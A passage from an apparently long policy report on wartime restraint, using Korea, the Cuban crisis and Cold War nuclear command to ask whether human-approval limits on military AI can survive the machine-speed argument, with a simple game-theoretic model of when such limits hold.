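A state can therefore gain by making itself visibly less able to surprise its enemy, or even by paying to improve the enemy's warning system. Schelling compared this to two distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it. *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (Schelling, 2005) presented such steps as compatible with national military policy, which might win the armed services' support. That is a more promising basis for restraint than asking generals to give something up for peace.

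### Korea

The Korean War of 1950–53 set an American-led United Nations force against North Korea and, from late 1950, China. The fighting was ferocious, but both sides observed unusual limits. Schelling's later book *Arms and Influence* lists them in passages collected in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026). The United States did not bomb China or use nuclear weapons. Its enemies did not bomb American bases in Japan or the port of Pusan, which supplied the UN army, and they attacked American ships only with fire from shore.

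The limit on US bombing at the Yalu River, which divides Korea from the Chinese region of Manchuria, meets this report's test for restraint. On 6 November 1950 the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1950) agreed with the UN commander, General Douglas MacArthur, that destroying the Yalu bridges would help protect his troops, but they allowed him to bomb only the Korean end. They told him to take "extreme care" to stay out of Manchurian territory and airspace, because China or even the Soviet Union might respond to what looked like an attack on Manchuria.

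MacArthur never accepted the ban on bombing Manchuria. In February 1951 he told Washington that his army could not safely attempt major operations in North Korea without strikes on Manchurian bases, according to the US Army history in Korean War Online's *The United Nations Strike Back*. Washington's commitment to the ban was conditional, since the State Department and the Joint Chiefs had already agreed that if large-scale air attacks on UN troops came from Manchuria, the United States would bomb the bases they came from.

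The Senate held hearings after President Harry Truman dismissed MacArthur in April 1951, and Smithsonian magazine's *The Redacted Testimony That Fully Explains Why General MacArthur Was Fired* describes what the military chiefs told senators in secret. The United States was already using 80 to 85 percent of its tactical air power in Korea. Its planes in the theatre were parked wing-tip to wing-tip on a few airfields, and its supplies moved freely by day while Chinese supplies had to move at night. General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said, "We are fighting under rather favorable rules for ourselves." The army chief, Joe Collins, recalled fearing that bombing beyond the Yalu would provoke Soviet air attacks on the Tenth Corps as it evacuated by sea from Hungnam.

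The chiefs had reason to defend the president's policy, and they testified after the decision. But the airfields and ports were in fact exposed. If either side escalated, the other could hit something valuable to it within hours.

#### The Soviet pilots

Soviet and American forces secretly broke a further limit, that they should not fight each other. *The Russians in MiG Alley*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, recounts that Soviet regiments flew MiG-15 fighters from Chinese airfields in Manchuria. American pilots first met the aircraft in November 1950. By 1952 US intelligence agencies had concluded that a "de facto air war" was under way with the Soviet Union. According to *Keeping the Adversary’s Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy, 2019), a review of a book by the political scientist Austin Carson, the agencies estimated that up to 30,000 Russians were involved, with more than 150 aircraft flying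 combat missions daily.

Moscow hid its pilots, and Washington kept the secret too after finding them. In *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), Carson argues that public exposure would have created pressure to escalate that neither government could easily resist. He calls the joint silence "tacit collusion". The case complicates the idea that visible lines are always safest, because the breach did less damage when the two governments could see it but the public could not. Winter-Levy points out that commercial satellites, smartphones and amateur investigators have since made such secrets harder to keep.

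The silence worked because Washington knew roughly what the Soviet pilots were doing and where. A government that discovered unexplained code in its missile warning network would know much less about what the intruder intended.

#### The unused bomb

The United States also refrained from using nuclear weapons in Korea. On 30 November 1950, as Chinese troops drove the UN army back, Truman told reporters that the United States was considering using the atomic bomb (Truman Library, 1950). The remark caused so much alarm that his staff issued a clarification the same day. A spokesman stressed that only the president, not MacArthur, could make that decision, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive.

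China had no nuclear weapons during the Korean War, and the Soviet Union had tested its first only in 1949, so fear of nuclear retaliation cannot fully explain why Truman did not use the bomb. He also needed to keep allied support and guard against a war in Europe. It was uncertain how much the bomb would have achieved against dispersed troops, so his decision reflected doubt about the weapon as well as restraint.

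The non-use of nuclear weapons in Korea mattered more later than it did at the time, because each war fought without them made any later use look more extreme. Schelling thought that a government wanting to be free to use them in future should have used them in Korea, even without a military need, so that everyone would come to regard them as ordinary.

### Cuba

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing missiles in Cuba that could reach much of the American mainland. President John F. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which he called a quarantine, over the invasion his military advisers recommended. Soviet ships carrying missiles began turning back on 25 October to avoid challenging it. On 27 October a Soviet missile shot down an American spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot, and Kennedy chose not to retaliate. The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita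 Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles after Kennedy had promised not to invade Cuba and had privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

Both leaders gave up attractive military options, and both had days to think. They also nearly lost control of events they did not know about.

#### The warheads on the island

The Soviet Union had 158 nuclear warheads in Cuba when the blockade began, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Cuban Missile Crisis*. The Kennedy administration did not know that nearly 100 of them were for short-range weapons. The National Security Archive (2013) lists 80 for cruise missiles, 12 for Luna rockets and six bombs for aircraft. The cruise missiles could have destroyed the American naval base at Guantánamo. American analysts had seen a Luna launcher in photographs by 25 October but discounted the possibility that nuclear warheads had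 come with it.

Historians and Soviet veterans disagree about whether the Soviet commander, General Issa Pliyev, could have used these weapons on his own authority. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that retired General Anatoly Gribkov said Pliyev had permission to use them if the Americans invaded. A written order from September 1962 would have allowed this if Pliyev lost contact with Moscow, but the defence minister never signed it. Gribkov and other veterans maintained that commanders had received the same instruction orally. Some historians deny that Pliyev ever had this authority. He certainly had the physical means to use the weapons, because only the long-range missiles needed codes from Moscow.

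As the crisis worsened, Moscow tightened its control. On 22 October it told Pliyev to prepare to fight off an invasion but excluded the nuclear warheads from that order. Five days later, *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV* (1962) "categorically" forbade him to use nuclear weapons without orders from Moscow. This counts against the assumption that leaders in a crisis always loosen control to act faster. But Moscow could tighten control only because the radio link still worked and fighting had not started. The National Security Archive thinks Soviet forces would still probably have used the short-range weapons in the first salvo against an American landing.

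#### Submarine B-59

Moscow had also sent four submarines towards Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. American ships hunted one of them, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges to signal it to surface. It surfaced on the night of 27 October with exhausted batteries. According to Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer on board, aircraft passed 20 to 30 metres overhead, dazzled the crew with searchlights and fired more than 300 shells around the boat.

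In the National Security Archive's (2022) reconstruction, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought that war had begun and called for an emergency dive and for the nuclear torpedo. He could not get below at once because a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and calmed Savitsky down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

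All of this relies on memories that the participants made public more than 30 years later, and the memories conflict. *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002) includes the account of the boat's radio intelligence officer, in which Savitsky's outburst came before the submarine surfaced and contributed to the decision to surface. Arkhipov avoided discussing the torpedo. But the accounts agree that Savitsky wanted to fire and that another officer's advice helped stop him.

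Neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev would have chosen to use that torpedo. The danger came from an exhausted officer, out of contact with Moscow, who misread a warning as an attack. A short delay and a colleague with a better view prevented disaster.

### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983 a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations were very bad, and less than four weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the alarm was false. He later explained that a real American attack would have involved far more than five missiles and that he distrusted the new system, though he admitted he had not been sure. Ground radar detected nothing in the minutes that followed. Sunlight reflecting off high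 clouds had apparently caused the false alarm.

Petrov probably deserves less credit for preventing a nuclear war than popular accounts often give him. He had no authority to launch anything, and the officers above him could also have waited for the radar. His reasoning was good but not foolproof, since an attacker might have opened with a handful of missiles aimed at Soviet leaders. The incident is better evidence for the value of time and a second source of information. Petrov had a few minutes to doubt the satellites, and the radar could show whether he was right.

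### Forces built for speed

While leaders talked about control, their armed forces prepared for the possibility that those leaders would be dead or out of reach. A government wants its nuclear weapons never to fire without permission and always to fire when ordered. An attack on the capital could make the second aim impossible. Predelegation, which means authorising subordinates before a crisis begins, makes the second aim easier to achieve but the first harder.

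President Dwight Eisenhower approved such authority in 1957, and senior American commanders received detailed instructions by the end of the decade. They could use nuclear weapons in specified emergencies if an attack left them no time or no way to reach the president. In January 1961 Kennedy's national security adviser warned him that a subordinate facing a large Soviet attack might start a nuclear war alone if he could not reach the president. Kennedy left the instructions in place, and Lyndon Johnson approved a revised version in 1964. The National Security Archive judged the unsigned Soviet order for Cuba to be very similar to American policy at the time.

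Because missiles in fixed silos might not survive a first strike, American and Soviet planners also prepared to launch on warning, while enemy warheads were still in the air. A missile flying between the two countries took about 30 minutes, and one fired from a submarine near the coast could take less than half that. This left a president perhaps ten minutes to decide, relying on warning systems that sometimes failed. On 9 November 1979, data from a simulated Soviet attack appeared on live American warning screens. Fighters took off before officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. A faulty computer chip caused another false alarm in June 1980.

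In the mid-1980s the Soviet Union went further and deployed Perimeter, a system for ordering retaliation after an attack had destroyed the leadership. Its designers considered a fully automatic version, but the one they built left the final decision to a small crew in a bunker, who could act only if the leaders had activated the system, communications had failed and sensors had detected nuclear explosions. Perimeter may have made hasty decisions less likely, because leaders who trusted it did not have to fire at the first warning. So even a state with a strong motive to remove people from a launch decision still left the final step to a human crew, though not to its leaders.

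In 1985 Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. They almost certainly meant it, but their missile crews remained ready to launch within minutes, and the statement gave neither leader more time to judge whether a warning of attack was real.

### Arms races and war

Political scientists have tried to determine whether arms races make war more likely. Michael Wallace's *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979) examined 99 serious disputes between great powers from 1816 to 1965. An arms race preceded 28 of them, and 23 of those (82 percent) ended in war, compared with 3 of the other 71 (4 percent). This difference would matter a great deal if arms races caused it.

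In 1980, Erich Weede criticized Wallace for dividing the world wars into many pairs of enemies and counting each pair separately, so that a few events accounted for most of the wars in the data. Wallace's index could also register an arms race when only one side was arming quickly. Paul Diehl, in *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look* (1983), merged the overlapping cases and required both sides to be building up. Of his 86 disputes, 12 came after a mutual build-up, and three of those (25 percent) escalated to war. Ten of the other 74 (14 percent) also did, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

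Susan Sample tried to settle the argument in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) by comparing the rival measures and controlling for other influences. She found that mutual build-ups made escalation to war more likely. Her later work found this pattern among major powers before the Second World War but not after it. Nuclear weapons are an obvious explanation, but major powers fought so few wars with each other after 1945 that any estimate for the period is fragile.

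All these studies began with disputes that had already started, so they would have missed any arms races that deterred rivals from disputes altogether. To avoid this problem, Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison's *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (2005) identified arms races among rival states from 1816 to 1993, whether or not a dispute followed. Rivals in an arms race had more disputes and more wars, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that arming kept the peace. A 2011 re-analysis by Rider, Michael Findley and Diehl found that the danger depended on the history of the rivalry and was concentrated in its later stages.

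It is hard to show that arms build-ups cause wars. Governments arm because they expect war, so that expectation could lead to both the build-up and the fighting. Controlling for rivalry helps, but no data set records what leaders privately expected.

These studies record whether war broke out but not whether states that had a weapon refrained from using it, so even a perfect estimate would not measure restraint. Britain and Germany, for example, armed heavily in the 1930s and then fought each other without using poison gas. The research gives reason to worry that an AI arms race could make a crisis more likely, but it doesn't show how either side would use its AI during that crisis.

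### What nuclear danger explains

Kennedy and Khrushchev were cautious over Cuba largely because they feared that a mistake could destroy their own countries within hours, and because there was a line that everybody recognised. These reasons explain less about Korea, where the United States held back from attacking China even though China had no nuclear weapons, partly because the ports and airfields American forces relied on were exposed to attack.

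Most uses of AI lack these advantages. Breaches would be hard to detect, and because faster targeting does not threaten a country's survival in a single step, each small increase looks tolerable. Armies have already used AI to choose targets in war, so a commander who does so in the next war will not be breaking a long tradition of abstaining.

Leaders also had time to decide in the Cold War crises they handled best. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that the superpowers kept proxy wars from spreading because they communicated directly, took hours to make decisions, kept some distance from their clients, and recognised the same nuclear red lines. They expect AI to strain several of these conditions, but allow that it could also improve crisis management.

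Fear of nuclear war could strengthen some limits on military AI. Attacking nuclear launch networks, or giving software the authority to fire nuclear missiles, would raise the danger that leaders fear most, and the Soviet decision to keep a crew inside Perimeter suggests that even anxious governments recognize this. Drones and targeting software do not raise the same fear unless someone aims them at nuclear forces. In the Korean War, neither side would bomb certain places or use nuclear weapons, but within those limits both armies fought as hard as they could. A war over Taiwan could likewise stay non-nuclear, and could even spare the Chinese mainland, while both sides used AI against each other's ships and aircraft as fast as their systems allowed.

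## The argument that machine speed overrides restraint, from 2012

Some fights already move too fast for people to direct. According to the machine-speed argument, AI will add many more, and a state in such a fight will drop any limit that makes its weapons wait for a person. Even leaders who sincerely want the limit might abandon it, because they think the side that waits will lose. The argument is strong for missile defence, cyber defence and drones that have lost their radio links. It is much weaker for decisions that widen a war, such as whether to bomb bases on the Chinese mainland, because taking an hour over them does little harm.

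### How the argument took shape

In 2012 the Pentagon issued its first policy on autonomous weapons, written by a team led by Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger. The policy covered only American weapons, so it could not settle what the United States would do if a rival adopted looser rules.

Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, said at a 2015 event that the military would need learning machines to cope with cyberattacks, jamming and missiles arriving at six times the speed of sound (Department of Defense, *Reagan Defense Forum*). The following March, he said the United States would not let a machine decide to kill, and would delegate only in "things that go faster than human reaction time", such as cyber and electronic warfare (Daily Herald, *The killer robot threat*).

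He doubted that his pledge would last. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, quote his warning that the United States might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" and would then have to decide how to compete. He admitted that the Pentagon had no full answer. His pledge was therefore conditional from the start, much like the promises not to use gas that lapsed if the enemy used it first.

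In a 2017 essay for the U.S. Naval Institute, the retired Marine general John Allen and the technology executive Amir Husain used the word "hyperwar" for fighting in which people make almost none of the decisions. They built the idea on the OODA loop, a model of combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A force that completes the cycle faster can keep changing the situation before its enemy has responded to the last change. Allen and Husain expected machines to cut the cycle to fractions of a second and the more autonomous side to win.

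They illustrated this with two fictional attacks on American destroyers. In the first, a cyberattack disables the ship's sensors and locks its crew out of their defences. A swarm of drones then cripples the ship within minutes, and the captain orders the crew to abandon ship. In the second, set in May 2027, defensive software blocks the cyberattack within microseconds and warns the crew. The captain releases a swarm of defensive drones with a sweep of his hand, and the ship survives. The second story shows how a limit might disappear in practice. The captain can release the swarm because his superiors gave him wider authority when tension rose, before anyone had fired. By the time the attack comes, the only decision left to him is whether to switch the system on. Because the outcome is invented, the story is not evidence that autonomy wins.

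Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, found that some Chinese military writers also expected combat to become too fast for human thought. Commanders would keep final authority without taking part in each decision. The PLA had no formal strategy for AI at the time, and Kania warned against treating these writers' views as its settled position. Much of their enthusiasm came from the 2016 defeat of the Go champion Lee Sedol by AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind. Influential PLA strategists took this as proof that machines could plan a war. Go is a questionable guide to war, though, because both players can see the whole board and neither can interfere with what the other sees.

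Work had predicted that authoritarian governments would be more willing to let machines shoot, because this would concentrate the power to act in a few leaders' hands. Kania's evidence is more mixed. PLA commanders distrust their subordinates and like to bypass them and direct individual units, which could make obedient machines attractive. But leaders who hate delegating to officers may not want to delegate to software either. The Communist Party also worries about control, and Kania mentions two chatbots that the Chinese company Tencent withdrew after they called the Party corrupt.

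Altmann, a physicist, and Sauer, a political scientist, worried more about what two automated forces might do to each other than about who would win. In their scenario, swarms of armed drones patrol close together during a crisis. Each swarm's software must react to signs of attack in a split second or risk losing the swarm. It might mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket's flame, or a malfunction for an attack, and fire. The other side's software would respond, and the two countries could be at war before anyone had decided to start one. Both men belong to a group that campaigns for arms control on robots, and they offered this danger as a reason for a ban. Scharre calls the same prospect a "flash war", but does not think it so easily justifies a general ban.

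The political scientist Michael Horowitz extended the argument to nuclear weapons. Fighting at machine speed can make a country win or lose a war faster, and he warned in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* that fear of a rapid defeat could lead a nuclear power to automate its first strike. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz 2026) describes less extreme responses, such as launch on warning or predelegation, that a government might turn to if it expected to lose within hours. On this account, drones and targeting software could put pressure on nuclear decisions even if nobody connected AI to a nuclear weapon.

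### The argument in steps

Put together, these writers' claims amount to roughly the following argument:

1. In some kinds of combat, a side that acts seconds or minutes sooner gains a large advantage.
2. Automated systems can find and attack a target faster than a person can review the attack.
3. A side that requires a person to approve each attack therefore pays for doing so, and pays more the faster its enemy becomes.
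4. Neither side can quickly tell whether the other still requires approval.
5. Each side therefore has reason to drop the requirement early, either to gain an advantage or because it suspects the enemy has already done so.
6. Once both have dropped it, their systems may react to each other faster than leaders can understand or stop.

A limit both governments would like to keep may therefore fail in a crisis, and the fighting may then grow in ways neither chose. Either can happen without the other. Two armies could stop requiring human approval and still fight a slow, contained war. Two ships could also start an unwanted battle without either crew breaking its rules, if both had legally switched on their automatic defences.

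The argument also relies on an unstated assumption that an advantage in a single exchange of fire carries over to the whole war. Much of the disagreement about machine speed is about this assumption. If it is wrong, a state could accept some losses to keep a limit, as the United States did when it left the Manchurian airfields alone.

### Where waiting for a person costs most

A missile flying just above the sea stays hidden behind the curve of the Earth until it is close. If a ship's radar first detects it 30 km away, the ship has 100 seconds before impact when the missile is flying at about 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound. At three times the speed of sound, the ship has about 30 seconds, and at the speed Work mentioned, about 15. If an officer needs 30 seconds to check the radar track and approve a shot, approval takes about a third of the time available against the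 slowest missile and all of it against the second.

The table compares this decision with others. Except for the missile's flight times, the figures are assumptions chosen to show how widely the harm from waiting can vary.

| Decision | Time available | Time a person needs | Share of available time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot down a missile just below the speed of sound | 100 seconds | 30 seconds | 30% |
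| Shoot down a missile at three times the speed of sound | 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 100% |
| Cut off malicious code spreading through a network | 5 seconds | 30 seconds | 600% |
| Send a drone against a missile launcher that will soon move | 10 minutes | 30 seconds | 5% |
| Order strikes on air bases on the mainland | 12 hours | 1 hour | 8% |

Navies solved the missile problem by moving the human decision earlier. Scharre told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025 that countries have had air defences with automatic modes since at least the 1980s. A person switches on the mode when an attack seems likely, and the system then shoots at whatever fits its settings. Few people object to this, because the targets are missiles and the system runs only briefly, around one ship. Work's exception for things faster than human reaction followed the same logic.

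In drone targeting, by contrast, approving one attack takes little of the ten minutes in the table, so speed alone is a poor reason to remove the operator. Jamming is a much better reason, because a drone that has lost its radio link cannot receive approval. A force that wants people to approve its attacks can therefore invest in links that are hard to jam, though this will not always work.

The volume of targets creates a different bottleneck. If software finds 200 targets an hour and a proper review takes three minutes, ten officers can keep up. At 2,000 targets an hour, the force needs a hundred officers. That is expensive but possible, whereas adding officers does not give a force more time before a missile arrives. An army that approves targets without examining them has often chosen to save staff or to strike faster than it can review.

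Human approval adds little delay to a strike on mainland bases. Planners must choose targets, aircraft must take off and missiles must fly, and leaders can confer during much of this. Speed could still matter if those leaders believed the enemy was about to destroy their aircraft on the ground. That would be Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack, a problem that existed long before AI.

### A simple model of when restraint holds

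A model of when a state benefits from breaking a limit first makes the argument more exact. Suppose two sides are fighting and both keep a limit, such as requiring a person to approve each drone attack. Each gains *R* per hour while both keep it. A side that breaks it alone gains *T* per hour, which is more than *R*. After a response lag of *L* hours, the enemy notices and breaks the limit too, and from then on each side gains *P* per hour, which is less than *R*.

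The fighting could end at any time. It does so at a constant rate of λ per hour, so it lasts 1/λ hours on average, and the chance that it is still going after *L* hours is e^(−λL). A side that keeps the limit can expect to earn *R*/λ in total. A side that breaks it can expect

[*T*(1 − e^(−λL)) + *P*e^(−λL)] / λ.

Keeping the limit is at least as good as breaking it when

e^(−λL) ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

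The left side is the chance that the fight lasts long enough for the enemy to respond. The right side is the threshold that this chance must clear. The threshold rises when breaking the limit is more tempting and falls when the consequences of both sides breaking it are worse.

If *R* = 3, *T* = 5 and *P* = 1, the bar is 0.5. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured such values for a war over Taiwan.

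| Situation | λ per hour | Average length | Lag | Chance of an answer | Bar | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow fight | 0.01 | 100 hours | 24 hours | 0.79 | 0.50 | Holds |
| Fast fight | 0.1 | 10 hours | 24 hours | 0.09 | 0.50 | Fails |
| Fast fight, breach noticed sooner | 0.1 | 10 hours | 6 hours | 0.55 | 0.50 | Holds |
| Fast fight, nuclear danger (*P* = −20) | 0.1 | 10 hours | 24 hours | 0.09 | 0.08 | Barely holds |

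In the fast fight, a state that breaks the limit will probably escape retaliation because the fighting will end first. Restraint holds if the enemy can respond within about seven hours. A small chance of retaliation will deter leaders only if the retaliation would be terrible. If a breach by both sides would create a serious danger of nuclear war, represented here by a loss of 20 per hour for each side, restraint holds even if the response takes up to about 25 hours.

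The speed of the fighting matters only relative to the speed of the response. With the original payoffs, restraint holds as long as the response lag is less than about 69 percent of the fight's average length. If AI made wars ten times shorter and also let each side notice breaches ten times sooner, the incentive to break the limit would not change. The machine-speed argument is incomplete because its proponents usually assume that attacks will speed up and say little about detection.

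Detection may still lag behind. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast AI with the missiles covered by a 1987 treaty between Washington and Moscow. Two Soviet missiles looked identical from outside, but inspectors could tell the banned one from the permitted one by measuring neutrons. Inspectors have no comparable test for a drone's approval step, which, as Altmann and Sauer point out, may be a single checkbox that a soldier could change back minutes after an inspection. A drone's behaviour gives some clues, since one that keeps finding new moving targets while jammed is probably choosing them itself, but working that out could take days of examining wreckage and video.

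In Morrow's data on earlier wars, the second violation usually came within five days of the first. If a side took the full five days to respond to a violation, a fight would need to last more than a week on average for restraint to hold under the original payoffs.

#### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that both sides know the payoffs, that the payoffs stay the same from hour to hour, and that the enemy always notices a breach eventually. It also leaves out the losses a side suffers if it keeps to the limit after its enemy has broken it. Only a state that distrusted its enemy would worry about those losses, but it would worry a great deal and might break the limit first to avoid them.

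More seriously, the model treats the end of the fighting as a matter of chance. A state may break a limit because doing so could win the war before the enemy responds, a far greater temptation than an extra two points an hour. This is the main worry about attacks on nuclear command networks. Trinkunas and Lin (2026) note that new technologies might let a state, without using nuclear weapons, cripple its rival's ability to retaliate, which could tempt it to strike first in a crisis. But the same attack might provoke nuclear use during the lag, which would reduce *T*. If *T* fell below *R*, breaking the limit would make no sense at any speed.

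The model also makes a quick response look better than it is. A government that responds within six hours deters cheating, but has less time to discover that the "breach" was a malfunction. After the gas attack at Jasło in 1939, the German command had time to judge that the attack was unauthorised, whereas an automatic response would have begun a gas war. The best lag is short enough to deter cheating and long enough for someone to check the facts, but in a very fast war there may be no lag that does both.

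### What happened when fast systems failed

No two armies have fought a flash war, so the evidence comes from other fields. On 6 May 2010, American share indices and several major stocks collapsed within minutes. Altmann and Sauer write that computerised trading at speeds no person could follow played an essential part. Circuit breakers, rules that halt trading automatically, stopped the fall. According to the US regulators' report, a five-second pause in one important futures market gave buyers enough time to return.

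The crash supports the claim that automated systems can interact in ways none of their owners intended, and faster than any of them can intervene. Unintended interactions can also happen slowly. In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other for weeks, until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million on Amazon. It ended when one of the sellers noticed.

It is harder to say what the crash implies about war. War is more dangerous in one respect, because no authority can halt two navies at once or cancel a missile strike, whereas a stock exchange can halt trading for everyone, and after the crash the exchanges cancelled some of the most absurd trades. But drones run out of fuel and ammunition, while trading programs deal with each other millions of times a day and can keep selling as long as someone will buy. A government could also build circuit breakers into its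 own forces, such as a rule that a swarm returns to base after ten minutes unless an officer extends its mission. It would do so more readily if its rival did the same, which again raises the problem of checking whether the rival has.

A closer example comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. They destroyed a British Tornado on 23 March, killing its crew of two, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot. British investigators found that the Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an enemy missile, and that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

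People were in the loop in the Tornado case, but they did not prevent the shootdown. Horowitz treats the shootdowns as examples of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over better evidence. He also describes experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, in which people who monitored a system with a reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people without one. They missed events the aid did not flag, and followed its advice even when their training and fully accurate instruments contradicted it. A rule that a person must approve each attack may therefore fail while it is still in force, if that person has a minute to decide and a screen showing an incoming missile.

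Because the Patriots killed allies, the mistakes did not start or widen a war. If an American battery made the same error over the Taiwan Strait, it would shoot down a Chinese aircraft. Beijing would have to judge whether the cause was a malfunction, as Berlin had to over Jasło, and might have much less time.

### Slow wars and fast fights

The oldest reply to the machine-speed argument is that wars take far longer than the decisions made in them. Ships need days or weeks to cross the Pacific, and factories need months to replace missiles. Even a single strike consists mostly of travel time. A missile flying 1,000 km at three times the speed of sound takes about 16 minutes, so if software cuts the launch decision from two minutes to two seconds, the attack takes about 16 minutes instead of 18. Horowitz similarly argues that even an attacker that knows where every mobile nuclear launcher is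 must send that information to its weapons, and the launchers may move before the weapons arrive.

Speed of command can matter even when it is far below machine speed. In Sempere's *Interview with a drone expert on the future of AI warfare* (2025), Scharre gives the example of the American advance on Baghdad in 2003. The idea is that a slower army is always responding to what happened hours ago. An army can gain this advantage and still have officers approve its attacks, since skipping approval to save 30 seconds per attack adds little to a lead of several hours.

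Allen and Husain think AI will make supply much easier, because robots need only energy and ammunition, not food, medical care or rest. But energy and ammunition are what armies run short of in a long war. If a swarm of a thousand drones attacks by crashing into its targets, repeating the attack takes another thousand.

Politics slows wars too. Leaders must consult allies, decide what they want and persuade the other side to accept it, and no software can do that at machine speed. In the model, these delays lower λ. A state is then more likely to face a response to any breach, which gives it more reason to hold back.

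Yet a slow war can contain very fast fights. A blockade of Taiwan might last for months, but a missile exchange between a ship enforcing it and a ship resisting it would be over in minutes. If one of the ships sank, leaders would still decide slowly how to respond, but from a much worse position. The reply therefore works well against the idea that machines will take over whole wars, which Scharre himself thinks may take several decades. It is a weaker defense of limits on the weapons that ships and aircraft use to defend themselves, which are the limits most likely to come under pressure in the first hours.

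### Judgment, doctrine and distrust

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay dispute the claim that machines can replace human decisions at all. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they argue that AI makes prediction easier, but that decisions also require good data and judgment about what matters, which become more valuable as prediction gets easier. An image classifier may give a 95 percent probability that a vehicle is a missile launcher. The decision to destroy it still depends on the aims of the war, because the launcher might carry nuclear missiles and its loss might frighten Beijing. Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect each side to attack the other's data, causing confusion and delay rather than the rapid robotic war that others foresee.

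Military doctrine has long included a similar claim. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* quotes the US Marine Corps manual, which states that a military decision is "not merely a mathematical computation". Johnson (2022) argues that John Boyd, who created the OODA loop, put great weight on orientation, the stage at which people use experience and instinct to make sense of what they see. A force that skips that stage may act on a mistake sooner. Scharre gives the example of telling troops that they may defend themselves but must not start a war. A good officer can usually work out what that means in a given situation, but Scharre doubts that a machine would.

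This is a strong reason for states to keep people involved, but a weaker reason to think they will. Work feared a rival whose machines made bad decisions quickly enough to win anyway. The value of human judgment may also shrink as AI improves. In 2015 Work cited a chess tournament ten years earlier in which two amateurs with three ordinary computers had beaten grandmasters and supercomputers. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. War is much messier than chess, and people still set its aims, but a commander may not see why a person should therefore choose which tank to hit first.

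Caitlin Talmadge, a political scientist, objects to blaming technology for escalation. In *Emerging Technology and Intra-War Escalation Risks* (2019), she concluded from Cold War evidence that new technology is sometimes necessary for escalation but rarely enough to cause it. States tend to seek technologies that suit strategies they have already chosen. If a military plans to blind its enemy in the first hour, AI will help it do so, but the plan is the greater danger. Legro's findings about the culture of each armed service also support this view.

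Horowitz expects governments that are confident their nuclear forces could survive an attack to avoid risky uses of AI, and vulnerable ones to be more tempted by them. Russia has talked of nuclear-armed underwater drones, while the US Air Force general responsible for bombers said in 2016 that he wanted a crew aboard the new B-21. Both countries had the technology available, but their fears and habits differed. Talmadge's argument is less reassuring, though, where the strategy already favours speed.

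Commanders may also hold back simply because they dislike weapons they cannot control. Horowitz argues that leaders want to keep their options open in a crisis, that militaries test their systems carefully, and that officers do not want to give a machine the power to cause a catastrophe. Altmann and Sauer, who are far more worried than Horowitz, agree that the risk of automated forces killing their own side, which the Patriot shootdowns demonstrated, encourages militaries to keep people involved.

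Such distrust changes with experience. Horowitz describes a cycle in which armies first expect too much of a new technology, then trust it too little after it disappoints them, and eventually learn what it can do. In the American Civil War, Union generals stuck with muzzle-loading rifles although better breech-loaders were available. He thinks the early overconfidence is the most dangerous stage, since armies may then rely on unproven systems. But once the systems have a good record, armies lose one of their main reasons for restraint.

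Distrust of military AI will probably last longest where a mistake would be worst and practice is impossible, as with nuclear launch. Nobody can train a warning system on a large set of real nuclear attacks, so it has little chance to build a record that would reassure a general. A drone can build such a record in a few months of fighting. Commanders also weigh the fear of malfunction against the fear of defeat. Within hours of Pearl Harbor, the US Navy dropped the rules restricting submarine attacks on merchant ships. A navy that had just lost two destroyers while its officers were checking radar tracks would probably switch on the automatic mode and leave it on.

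## The case against accepting limits during a conflict, and the replies, 2018–2026

According to the machine-speed argument, limits on military AI will break under pressure. Some American strategists go further and argue that the United States should not accept them at all. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt as chair and Robert Work as vice chair. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its 2021 report, NSCAI opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) opposed AI arms control of any kind in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank near Washington. Both texts are about treaties rather than orders given during a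 war, so their arguments need some adapting to apply here.

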